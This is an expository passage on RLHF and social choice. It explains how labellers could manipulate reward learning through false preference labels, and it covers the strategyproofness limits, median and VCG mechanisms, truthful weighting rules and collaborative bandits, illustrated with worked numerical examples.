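Developers of language models already use something close to the Borda count, though few intend to. They do so through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the dominant way of training a model on people's preferences.

### From labels to a trained model

With several labellers, RLHF has four steps:

1. A labeller reads a prompt and two answers to it, and marks the answer they prefer.
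2. The developers assume that labels follow the *Bradley-Terry model*. Answer x then beats answer y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))), where r is the reward of an answer. If the rewards are equal, the label is a coin toss. If x leads by 1 point, it wins 73 percent of the time.
3. They find the reward function r that makes the recorded labels most probable, pooling the labels from everyone.
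4. They train the language model to give answers with a high fitted reward, while keeping it close to the model they started from.

The Bradley-Terry model is Boltzmann-rational choice between two arms. The problem arises in the third step, which fits one reward function to people who each have their own. Gölz and colleagues call the result the reward function of a "mythical" user, whose preferences best fit the pooled labels but may not resemble any real person's.

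In bandit terms, the possible answers are the arms, the labels are the demonstrations, and the trained model's later answers are the assistant's actions. Preference-based training avoids one problem from the bandit, because the developers choose the pairs of answers and so can ask Ana and Ben about a compromise that neither would have picked unprompted.

But the protection against false choices also disappears, because a labeller usually gets nothing that depends on which answer they mark. The demonstration weight β is therefore about zero, and collecting more labels will not raise it above the threshold that kept Ana honest at lunch. If a user picks one of two answers and the conversation continues from there, the choice affects them, but that one conversation matters little compared with all the later ones.

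### Where the comparison with the bandit fails

A labeller can lie only about the pairs on their screen, and may never see the answer they would most like to promote. But a fitted reward function generalises, so a label that favours one long answer can raise the reward of long answers to thousands of other prompts.

Labellers also far outnumber the people in an office. If thousands of people label the same kind of answer, one of them can change the result only when it is nearly tied, so most lies by a single labeller would have no effect.

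Many labellers are paid workers who may never use the model. If they never do, both terms of the bandit's utility, for the demonstration and for the later action, are close to zero, so the theory doesn't predict what they will do. They probably have more reason to work fast than to lie. The theorems are about people who care how the model turns out, such as users whose feedback trains it or campaigners who volunteer as labellers.

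A label may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines inconsistent labelling in two datasets of human judgments. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. The models of strategic labelling assume that everyone has a fixed reward function, which they may or may not report truthfully. If some people have no such function for the answers in front of them, they can neither report it truthfully nor misreport it.

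### Lying about a feature

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of labellers who do care. In its model, every answer has known features, and a labeller's reward from an answer is a weighted sum of them. Each labeller receives a fixed set of pairs of answers. To lie, they pick false weights and label every pair as someone with those weights would. The designer wants to maximise the average reward of the labellers, who are assumed to be representative of the public.

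They show that two published methods are not strategyproof. One of these, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the model so that the worst-off labeller does as well as possible. Suppose the two features are detail and plain language. Ana cares only about detail, with a weight of 1, and Ben gives each feature a weight of 0.5. (The features and names are added here, but the numbers are the paper's.)

| | Detail | Plain language | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
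|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If Ana and Ben both label honestly, the method chooses answer 1, because the worse-off person gets 0.5 from it and only 0.375 from answer 2. If Ana instead labels as if she disliked plain language as much as she likes detail, with weights of 1 and −1, answer 1 appears to be worth nothing to her, so the method switches to answer 2. Ana's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls to 0.375.

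This assumes that the model always gives the same answer. If it can mix them, the method would give answer 2 only four times in seven after this lie, and Ana would get about 0.64. But she can do better with a milder lie. With weights of 0.4 and −0.4, she appears to get 0 from answer 1 and 0.3 from answer 2, which is less than Ben gets in either case. Because the method protects whoever appears worst off, it then uses only her report and gives answer 2 every time, so people have a reason to appear badly off.

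Maximising the total instead doesn't help. Suppose Ben cares only about plain language, with a weight of 1. The honest totals are 1 for answer 1 and 0.75 for answer 2. If Ana again claims weights of 1 and −1, answer 1 drops to 0.5 and answer 2 wins. Ana gains 0.25, while Ben's value falls to 0.

### How one labeller can ruin the result

In those examples, Ana misrepresents a feature that Ben cares about. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a lie can do much more damage if it concerns a feature that nobody cares about. The following example is a version of their construction with eleven labellers, whose weights can't exceed 1 in size.

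| | Accuracy | Jokes | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

Ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. Ana cares only about jokes, with a weight of 1. Answer 1 is worth 0.98 to the group and answer 2 is worth 0.1, all of it to Ana. Honest labels therefore lead to answer 1.

Ana can't exaggerate her love of jokes, because her weight on them is already at the limit, but she can label as if she cared only about emoji, which fill answer 2. Answer 2 then seems to be worth 0.99, slightly more than answer 1, and a method that maximises the total picks it. The group's real total falls from 0.98 to 0.1. If answer 2 had fewer jokes, the group would lose almost all of its total, and Ana would still gain slightly. The other labels don't offset hers, because labellers who don't care about emoji provide no evidence against them.

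Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. This is true in the worst case, but their construction relies on the other labellers caring very little. The ten honest labellers would pick answer 1 over answer 2 only about 52 percent of the time, while Ana, when lying, picks answer 2 about 73 percent of the time. If their weights were 0.2 instead of 0.1, answer 1 would be worth 1.96 and her lie would fail. In the general version, each honest labeller's weight shrinks as more honest labellers are added, so together they only just match one liar. The example is more worrying for details of style, where most people are nearly indifferent, than for things most people feel strongly about.

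### What a strategyproof method would lose

A designer could insist on a strategyproof method, meaning one under which honest labelling is a dominant strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any such method can perform badly. Let N be the number of labellers (they call it *k*, which here stands for how precisely people choose). If rewards run from 0 to 1, then in the worst case the average reward under a strategyproof method is at least (N − 1)/N below the best possible, and the method achieves at most 1/N of the best possible welfare, or 10 percent with ten labellers. More data doesn't help, because the proof applies even if the method has everyone's exact reports.

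The proof turns the training method into a voting rule. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own, so that voters can rank the answers in any order. A voter's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second is worth just under 1, and the rest are worth next to nothing. The rule elects whichever answer the training method would produce. If nobody can gain by lying to the method, nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking either. By Gibbard's theorem, a rule that doesn't use chance must then have a dictator or at most two possible outcomes, and both are bad for a group of ten:

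- Suppose Ana is the dictator. She ranks answer 1 first and answer 2 second, while the other nine rank answer 2 first and answer 1 last. The rule picks answer 1, which is worth about 1 to the group. Answer 2 is worth almost 10.
- Suppose only two answers can win, and everyone's two favourites are among the others. The group gets next to nothing, when it could have had 10.

Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, so the proof also has to cover random methods. For these, Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example like Ana and Ben's lunches, in which ten labellers each have a different favourite but all rank the same compromise second. They cite Gibbard as showing that a strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of dictatorships and rules with two possible outcomes. A dictator never picks the compromise, and if there are many answers, the two-outcome rules rarely do.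 The group can therefore expect a total value of about 1, while the compromise would give them almost 10.

This step has a gap, because Gibbard's result allows any unilateral rule, not just dictatorships. A rule that picks a labeller at random and then tosses a coin between their top two answers is also strategyproof. In this example it picks the compromise half the time, for an expected total of about 5.5.

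The bound seems to hold with a different example. Each labeller ranks the compromise hundredth, below 99 answers that no other labeller likes, and values all hundred at almost 1. If the rule treats all answers alike, its unilateral part, which uses one person's list, can't give a lower place on that list a better chance than a higher one, because the person would then gain by changing the order. This part therefore picks the compromise at most 1 percent of the time. Any other answer is worth at most about 1 to the group, so the expected total is at most about 1.1, allowing for the two-outcome rules. Moving the compromise further down the lists brings the total as close to 1 as one likes.

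This example needs about a thousand answers for ten labellers. Any such example needs many answers, because picking one of M answers at random is strategyproof and achieves, on average, at least 1/M of the best possible welfare. A company that asks its users to choose among five versions of a model can therefore guarantee 20 percent, however many users it has. For the text a language model might write, M is too large for this guarantee to be useful.

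Random dictatorship reaches the 1/N limit if no reward is negative. It picks each labeller's favourite answer with probability 1/N, and that answer is worth at least as much to them as the one that is best for the group. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies how to combine labellers' reported preferences, also uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof method.

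The guarantee gets worse with every new labeller, but that is not necessarily a reason to hire fewer of them. The theorem is about methods that leave no profitable lie in any situation, including ones where a thousand people are split in just the wrong way. It gives little information about how much people would gain by lying to an ordinary method, and in a large group that gain is usually small.

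### The Borda count inside reward learning

The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues attack estimate a separate reward function for each labeller or group. Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward fitted to pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

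The best-fitting rewards rank answers in the order of their win rates. Suppose the fitted rewards predict that an answer will win 60 percent of its comparisons, when it really wins 70 percent. Raising its reward would make the recorded labels more probable, so these rewards can't be the best fit. At the best fit, the predicted win rate matches the real one for every answer. Since an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, it also has a higher real one.

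The theorem assumes that every pair comes up equally often, that data is unlimited and that the reward function can take any form. A real reward model is a neural network trained on a limited set of pairs, so it will follow the Borda count only roughly. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up with this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

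Siththaranjan and colleagues note that, under the Borda count, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each compare all pairs of four answers without mistakes. Ana ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, while Ben and Cleo rank them 2, 1, 3, 4. The table shows how many comparisons each answer wins.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, honest | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
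| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cleo | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total if Ana is honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Total if Ana buries answer 2 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Answer 2 wins if everyone is honest. Ana can make answer 1 win by changing only two of her six labels. She marks answers 3 and 4 as better than answer 2, which takes two wins away from answer 2 and leaves answer 1 with the highest total. She stays honest about the pair that matters to her, answers 1 and 2, because her honest label already favours answer 1. As with the emoji, she changes the result through comparisons that have little to do with what she wants.

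This lie wouldn't work if the developers looked at which answer beats each of the others, because Ben and Cleo still outvote Ana on every pair that includes answer 2. *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, uses these pairwise results to look for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. Here it would choose answer 2 whether or not Ana lied. But by Gibbard's theorem, other lies must succeed against it, because it is neither a dictatorship nor a random dictatorship.

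### What is lost when every label is honest

Much of the harm in RLHF with several labellers can occur even when every labeller is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the labellers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose a mention of the grant is worth −1 point to each well-off student and 50 points to each of the others. If 80 percent are well off, the mention is worth 9.2 points to the average student, but 80 percent of honest labels count against it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that conventional methods often favour the more widely held opinions.

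Having a majority who prefer the better answer isn't enough either. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that in some groups the majority prefers the answer with the higher average reward in every pair, yet the fitted reward still gets the order wrong. They also proved that no method that always gives the same output for the same data can recover the order of average rewards for every group, however many error-free comparisons it has. The fitted order is right if people's disagreements look like the same random noise around every answer, which may be a fair description of small differences in taste but not of disagreements about the Pell Grant.

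The researchers tested a related problem on real labels. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the labels mark the more helpful of two answers and half mark the less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on these labels and had them score pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a model into doing harm. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 4 percent of the prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness labels for 52 percent, and the one trained on both for 25 percent. Nobody had lied, but the model trained on both sets had no information about which question each label answered.

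Part of this can be repaired without knowing who labelled what. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagreed or were answering different questions. When the researchers scored each answer by the low end of its range, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher for only 13 percent of the jailbreaks. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66 percent, the same as without low-end scoring and slightly below the ordinary pooled model's 68 percent.

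If people make mistakes, their labels contain some information about how strongly they feel, as Ana's slips at lunch did. Gölz and colleagues compared how well different methods use this information when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with each person's own rewards. At k = 5, Nash learning guarantees a welfare ratio of about 2.5, the best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. RLHF's guarantee is strictly worse, though its ratio is at most 6.4 if training can change the model freely.

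But the fourth step of RLHF keeps the trained model close to the original, which can make the ratio much larger. Here is an example based on their proof, with k = 5.

| | Reward for 97% of people | Reward for 3% of people | Average reward | Wins against answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| Answer 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | |

Answer 3 is clearly the best. But suppose the original model almost never gives it, and the trained model must stay too close to the original to start giving it. The choice is then effectively between answers 1 and 2. If answer 3 appears in the comparisons a thousand times as often as either of the others, the fitted rewards for answers 1 and 2 depend almost entirely on how they do against answer 3. Answer 2 does slightly better because it has a few keen supporters, so RLHF selects it. People get 0.03 on average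 when they could have had 0.19, a ratio of about 6.5. At k = 10, a similar example with a smaller minority gives a ratio of about 600.

Nash learning avoids this because it compares the answers that the model can give. Answer 1 beats answer 2 about 71 percent of the time, so Nash learning chooses answer 1. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning's guarantee doesn't depend on how close the model has to stay to the original. Their example against RLHF needs a large mismatch between the answers that labellers see and those the model tends to give. They leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match, which developers could arrange by having people label the model's own answers.

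All these ratios are worst cases, and the one measurement on real preferences found a much lower ratio. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-off group had an average ratio of 1.28, so it got about 78 percent of what the best single choice for that group would have given it.

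Their method lowered this ratio to 1.08 by serving different coffees to different groups, much as Ana and Ben would have been better off with separate thermostats. It extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group at once, even when the groups overlap. A group whose members nearly all share a favourite can get close to its best possible welfare. The guarantee assumes that comparisons reflect people's real preferences and that the system is given each person's correct group memberships. If people could choose which group to declare, someone who preferred another group's coffee would have a reason to lie about their group.

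## Rules and payments meant to keep labellers truthful

With N labellers, a strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/N of the best possible welfare in the worst case. To do better, a designer has to change the setting, for example by introducing payments or checking labels against facts.

### Taking the median of what people want

Kleine Buening and colleagues, who proved the limit, also propose a way around it, which they call the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's recorded labels most probable. The method has four steps:

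1. Estimate each labeller's weights on the features from that person's labels alone.
2. Around each estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights the person labelled with. The more labels there are, the smaller the region.
3. For each feature, take the median of everyone's weights. Since each person's weights could lie anywhere in their region, the result is a range of possible medians.
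4. Score every model that training could produce by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

The median protects against exaggeration for the same reason it did with the thermostat. Ana's lie about emoji worked because one extreme weight moved the total. With ten other labellers who put no weight on emoji, the median is 0 whether she claims a weight of 1 or 1,000.

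That isn't enough to make honesty the best strategy, because the model may have to trade one feature against another. Suppose it can give either a detailed answer or a brief one.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cleo | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.05 |

If everyone is honest, brevity has both the higher median and the higher total. But if Ana claims a weight of 0.9 on detail, the median for detail rises to 0.8 and the model gives the detailed answer. Ana's reward goes up from 0.5 to 0.6, while the group's total drops from 2.05 to 1.6.

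Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the achievable combinations of features form a box, so the model can set each feature to its upper or lower limit independently of the others. Only the sign of each median then matters: the model should maximise every feature with a positive median and minimise every feature with a negative one. With an odd number of labellers, the method therefore amounts to a separate majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. As in a vote between two arms, nobody can gain by voting against their own preference.

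The assumption also explains how the method avoids the 1/N limit. In the proof of that limit, each answer has its own feature, so a model that gives one answer more often must give the others less often. Real answers have similar trade-offs. For example, a model can't make the same answer as detailed and as brief as possible, so the box seems a poor description of many features people disagree about.

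### What the median guarantees

Even with the box, honesty is only approximately the best strategy, because the developers see noisy labels instead of the weights. Suppose Ana likes jokes slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and the developers estimate from her labels that this weight is between −0.1 and 0.3. Ben clearly likes jokes and Cleo clearly dislikes them, so Ana's weight is the median. Since her weight could be positive or negative, the cautious choice is a neutral amount of jokes. If Ana labels as if her weight were 0.8, the estimated range no longer includes 0 and the model tells as many jokes as it can. But she gains only about 0.1, because her true weight had to be small for its sign to be in doubt.

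In general, a labeller's gain from lying is, with high probability, at most a constant times

κ √((d + log(N/δ)) / n)

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of labels from each person, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Four times as many labels halve the bound. The number κ is large when a labeller's pairs reveal little about some feature. If none of Ana's pairs differ in their use of emoji, for instance, her labels contain no information about her view of emoji and the bound is useless. The pairs have to cover every model that training might produce, since a lie could lead to any of them.

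The constant also depends heavily on how large rewards can be. If the largest possible reward is 5 instead of 1, the bound on the estimation error is about 30 times as high, and it takes almost 900 times as many labels to bring it back to its original level. As in the bandit model, people who rarely choose the option they like less by mistake reveal little about how strong their preferences are.

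The second guarantee concerns welfare. If everyone is honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(d log(N/δ) / N) + N κ* √((d + log(N/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures only how well the pairs cover the best model. The first part allows for the difference between the median and the average, and the second for estimation errors. Doubling the number of labellers doubles the second part unless each of them gives four times as many labels, which means eight times as many in total. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same bound holds if people exaggerate in the direction of their real preferences, since this only makes the signs easier to read.

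However, the first part relies on a lemma that seems wrong as stated. The lemma implies that the median approaches the average as the number of labellers grows. This is true when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the college chatbot example, a mention of the Pell Grant has a median value of −1 and an average value of 9.2, no matter how many students label, so the median rule would leave the grant out, as ordinary RLHF did.

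The method prevents exaggeration by discarding how strongly people feel, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to maximise total reward. The paper includes no experiments that might show how often this matters.

### Charging people for their influence

Charging people can reveal how strongly they feel, because they risk losing money if they exaggerate. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

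Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo value three lunch places in dollars.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Cleo | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 11 |

If everyone is honest, the mechanism picks arm 2. Without Ana, it would have picked arm 3, worth 11 to Ben and Cleo. They get 8 from arm 2, so Ana pays 3. Without Ben, it would have picked arm 1, worth 11 to Ana and Cleo. They get 7 from arm 2, so Ben pays 4. Cleo pays nothing, because arm 2 is one of the best options for Ana and Ben combined.

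Ana keeps 4 − 3 = 1. If she claims that arm 1 is worth 11 to her, it wins with a total of 13. But Ben and Cleo get only 2 from it instead of 11, so Ana pays 9 for a lunch she values at 9. In general, she keeps the group's total from the chosen arm, counting her true value, minus 11, which is 0, 1 and 0 for the three arms. She therefore wants the assistant to pick the arm with the highest total, and honesty is her dominant strategy.

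Gibbard's theorems don't forbid this, because VCG restricts people's preferences by assuming that everyone wants more money and values it in the same units as lunch. Money also provides the common scale that the bandit model got by making everyone's rewards sum to 1. But VCG measures how much people care by what they would pay, which gives more influence to people with more money.

The payments are another problem. The three colleagues get lunches worth 12 dollars and pay 7, which leaves them 5. If the 7 dollars leave the group, the colleagues would have been better off going to any one of the three places every day without a mechanism. Sharing the money among them could give them a new reason to lie, because each person's report affects what the others pay.

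VCG also doesn't stop people from lying together. If Ben and Cleo both claim that arm 3 is worth 100 to them, it wins, and neither pays anything because the other's claim would have been enough for it to win. Ben ends up with 6 instead of 1, and Cleo with 5 instead of 3.

### Payments based on comparisons

VCG normally requires people to state a numerical value for every option. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates these values from comparisons instead. Its main example is an electricity grid that needs households to shift some of their heating or laundry to other times. Most people couldn't say exactly how much a later wash would inconvenience them, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer.

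The planner first chooses the most informative comparisons. With *d* features, d(d + 1)/2 different pairs are enough (55 for ten features), but the planner has to repeat them to average out the noise. It then estimates each household's costs from its answers alone, assuming the Bradley–Terry model, and uses these estimates to find the cheapest plan and the payments. Because the households bear costs rather than receive benefits, the planner aims to pay each one the amount that its participation saves the others.

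The formula in the paper seems to contain an error. It compares the others' costs under the chosen plan with their lowest costs under any feasible plan, including plans in which the household does all the work, so each household would owe money. For honest households to break even, as stated in the paper, the comparison should presumably use plans that exclude the household.

Landolt and colleagues prove that, with high probability, nobody can gain more by answering falsely than an error that shrinks as d/√K, where K is the number of comparisons each person makes. An honest person loses at most the same amount by taking part, and if everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the lowest possible by at most about N times the error. The guarantee covers any pattern of false answers, including one that changes from question to question, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues consider only liars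 who label consistently with some false set of weights. Landolt and colleagues also don't need the box, but they assume that the planner knows how precisely each person chooses.

In a version with T rounds, the planner alternates between asking questions and acting on the answers. Its total regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), so its average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/3). To reduce that average by a factor of ten, the planner needs about a thousand times as many rounds.

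Applying this to a language model would be harder. To charge labellers for their influence on a shared model, the developers would have to work out, for each labeller, which model they would have trained without that person. They would also be charging people whom they normally pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them often impractical.

### Giving more weight to people who turn out to be right

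A platform that deals with the same people repeatedly can reward honesty with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan proposed this for language models in 2024. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, develop the idea for platforms such as navigation apps. In each round, workers see pairs of answers, for example one that says a road is congested and one that says it is clear. Each worker reports a probability that the first answer is right, and the platform trains its model on a weighted average of the reports. Road sensors later show which answer was correct, and the platform updates each worker's weight:

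new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α is a small number that sets how fast weights fall.

Workers want as much weight as possible over time because it brings them influence or pay. Scoring their reports by squared error makes honesty the best way to get it. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the road is congested. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 0.8, it is 0.28, and if she reports 1, it is 0.4.

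Other plausible rules fail this test. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, a worker gets a weight of 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for a larger error. Ana's expected weight is then 0.3 if she truthfully reports 0.6, but 0.6 if she reports 0.8. Hao and Duan also show that *Hedge*, a standard method in which weights fall exponentially with the error, encourages confident workers to overstate their confidence.

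The proof, however, measures a worker's influence by their weight, whereas their influence on the average depends on their share of the total weight. Suppose Ana is one of ten workers with equal weights. The other nine are certain that the road is congested, and she thinks the chances are even. If the others are wrong, they lose weight, so whatever weight Ana has left gives her a larger share. She therefore gains by leaning towards the outcome in which they are wrong. With the value of α that Hao and Duan recommend for ten workers and 500 rounds, the report that maximises her expected share in the next round is about 0.49 instead of 0.5. The incentive is small, but the rule is not exactly truthful for someone who cares about influence.

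The regret here is the platform's total squared error minus that of the best single worker. After T rounds with N honest workers, it is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For five workers and 500 rounds, that is about 60, or 0.12 a round. This is a weak guarantee, because always reporting 0.5 gives an error of only 0.25 a round. After 50,000 rounds, the bound falls to about 0.012 a round. If the sensors give the wrong answer with a small probability ε, a worker's best report is at most ε from their true belief, and the bound on the regret per round rises by 2ε.

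Hao and Duan tested the rule with five simulated workers. One was off by at most 0.1, and the other four by between 0.45 and 0.85. After 500 rounds of 20 questions each, the accurate worker had more than 90 percent of the total weight. When the platform could ask only one worker per round, a modified rule gave the accurate worker close to 80 percent after 2,500 rounds. These tests were easy, because the second-best worker was about as accurate as someone who always reports 0.5. They also measured how fast the platform finds an honest expert, not how well it resists a liar.

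They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to use reports from several devices to judge whether radio channels were busy. They report significant gains over other ways of combining the reports. Each question in that test also had a correct answer.

### What "truthful" means without a correct answer

No measurement can show whether a joke improves an answer. In Hao and Duan's model, a worker's "preference" is a belief about a fact, and being truthful means reporting that belief. In the models of Kleine Buening and of Landolt, being truthful means reporting what one wants.

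If the developers treat the majority's label as the correct answer, labellers have a reason to report what they expect the majority to prefer. Suppose a student who needs the Pell Grant thinks there is a 20 percent chance that most labellers will prefer the answer that mentions it. To keep their weight, the student should report 0.2, whatever their own preference. Hao and Duan make a similar criticism of an existing method, which estimates the correct answers from the workers' own reports and so lets workers gain weight by siding with the majority.

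The rule's goal, to do as well as the best single worker, doesn't suit preferences either. In the tests, almost all the weight went to one person, which is sensible for traffic reports but would create a dictator on questions of taste. Hao and Duan also prove that the median's regret grows in proportion to T even when everyone is honest, because the median doesn't learn to follow the most accurate worker. Not following any one person is an advantage when the group's preferences differ.

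Even for questions of fact, the rule assumes that workers care only about their weight. Someone who wants the app to send traffic away from their own street may accept a lower weight. In the last round, they have no future weight to lose, so the rule doesn't deter them from lying.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for careless labellers without knowing any correct answers. They show each user pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive people might prefer the stronger model's answer 70 percent of the time, while someone who clicks at random would choose it 50 percent of the time. In that case, telling the two apart with 95 percent accuracy takes roughly 70 comparisons per user. The developers then train only on labels from people who seem attentive.

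A strategic labeller could pass this check by answering honestly on most pairs and lying only about the few they care about. An honest labeller with unusual tastes might fail it. If Ben prefers the weaker model's plainer style half the time, his record looks the same as if he had tossed a coin. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their questions differ, but that wouldn't separate people who ask the same questions but like different answers.

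### Sharing the work of exploration

Some researchers study a group in which everyone wants the same thing but nobody yet knows which arm provides it. Suppose several people with identical tastes move to a new town. If they share what they learn about its lunch places, each eats fewer bad lunches. But each would rather go to the place that looks best so far and let the others try the rest.

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Learning under Strategic Behavior*, use fines to discourage cheating. Participants choose arms privately and occasionally report an estimate of the rewards to a coordinator, who sends back the combined data of the others. They can cheat by exploring too little or by adding a fixed bias to their estimates. The coordinator sees neither their choices nor their rewards, but can compare each participant's estimate with data from the others that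 the participant hasn't seen yet. Someone who has explored too little has a noisier estimate, which tends to differ more from those data.

The fine rises rapidly with the difference. With one setting of the formula, it is 0.03 for a difference of one standard deviation, about 6 for three, and about 5,000 for five. An honest participant's average fine is zero, because small payments for very small differences offset the fines. For someone who explores too little, large differences are common enough to make the expected fine infinite. Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that nobody gains by cheating as long as the others are honest. That condition makes it weaker than a dominant strategy. In this equilibrium, working together reduces each person's regret by a factor of about √M for M participants, so 25 people would each have about a fifth of the regret they would have alone.

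An infinite expected fine requires unlimited fines, which no real coordinator could collect. If fines were capped, a little free-riding might be worthwhile. In the simulations, including one based on film ratings, free-riding lowered a participant's regret, but the larger fines made it unprofitable. The fines clearly separated free-riders from honest participants when the free-riders did up to 75 percent of the required exploration, but not reliably when they did 90 percent or more. Honest participants also paid large fines when rewards were much noisier than the coordinator had assumed.

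Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that under these fines, when participants report only once, no one free-rides in any equilibrium, but participants may all add the same bias to their estimates. The coordinator can only compare the reports with each other, so it can't detect an error they all share.

Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, use no money at all. Their participants can prove which arm they pulled and what reward it gave, but they can also keep this to themselves. What keeps them cooperating is the threat of losing access to everyone else's results. Each round goes as follows:

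1. Each participant works out whether staying in the group is worth more to them than continuing alone. Anyone for whom it isn't leaves for good.
2. The others pull the arms that a common plan assigns to them and show one another which arms they pulled.
3. Those who followed the plan share their rewards and pass on any they receive, so that everyone still in the group has the same information.

The order matters because, if people shared their rewards before showing which arms they had pulled, someone could pull the arm that looked best and collect everyone else's results before being caught.

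Barnea and colleagues prove that following these steps is a Nash equilibrium, and that a simple extension makes the threat of exclusion credible after any history. With suitable plans, regret per person falls in proportion to 1/m or 1/√m for m participants, close to what people who never cheat could achieve. But the game also has worse equilibria. In one, everyone explores alone and shares nothing. In another, one person explores and tells the others everything, while they contribute nothing.

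Neither approach would keep Ana and Ben honest about their favourite lunches. The newcomers all benefit when the group's information becomes more accurate, so their main temptation is to leave the work to others, but Ana can gain when the assistant is wrong about what she likes. The coordinator can't check her report against Ben's, since honest people with different tastes will disagree. And if the assistant excluded her for a suspicious demonstration, it would have no information about what she wants and could no longer act for both of them.

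## Simulated manipulation of systems that learn from people

Gibbard's theorems show that people can sometimes gain by distorting their choices, but not that they can work out how. For *feature matching*, a common way of teaching robots by example, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand.

### Why averaging invites exaggeration

A feature is something countable about behaviour, such as how often a robot visits the kitchen. An assistant that uses feature matching learns a reward under which its behaviour has the same average features as the demonstrations. Suppose Ana and Ben each steer an office robot for a day. Ana wants 10 kitchen visits a day, and Ben demonstrates 2. If Ana honestly demonstrates 10, the robot makes 6 visits a day on average. If she demonstrates 18, it makes the 10 she wants. If the battery allows only 12 visits, she can demonstrate at most 12, and the robot makes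 7.

In the later of the two 2020 papers, Fickinger and colleagues give the general formula. With N people, a person's best demonstration has features as close as possible to

N × (the features they want) − (the sum of the features the others demonstrate)

With several features, this is a list of numbers, and "close" means the smallest sum of squared differences. In a larger group, Ana has to exaggerate more. If nine colleagues each demonstrate 2 visits, she would have to demonstrate 10 × 10 − 18 = 82 to bring the average to 10. With a limit of 12, exaggerating raises the average only from 2.8 to 3.0, but she still has a reason to demonstrate 12 instead of 10.

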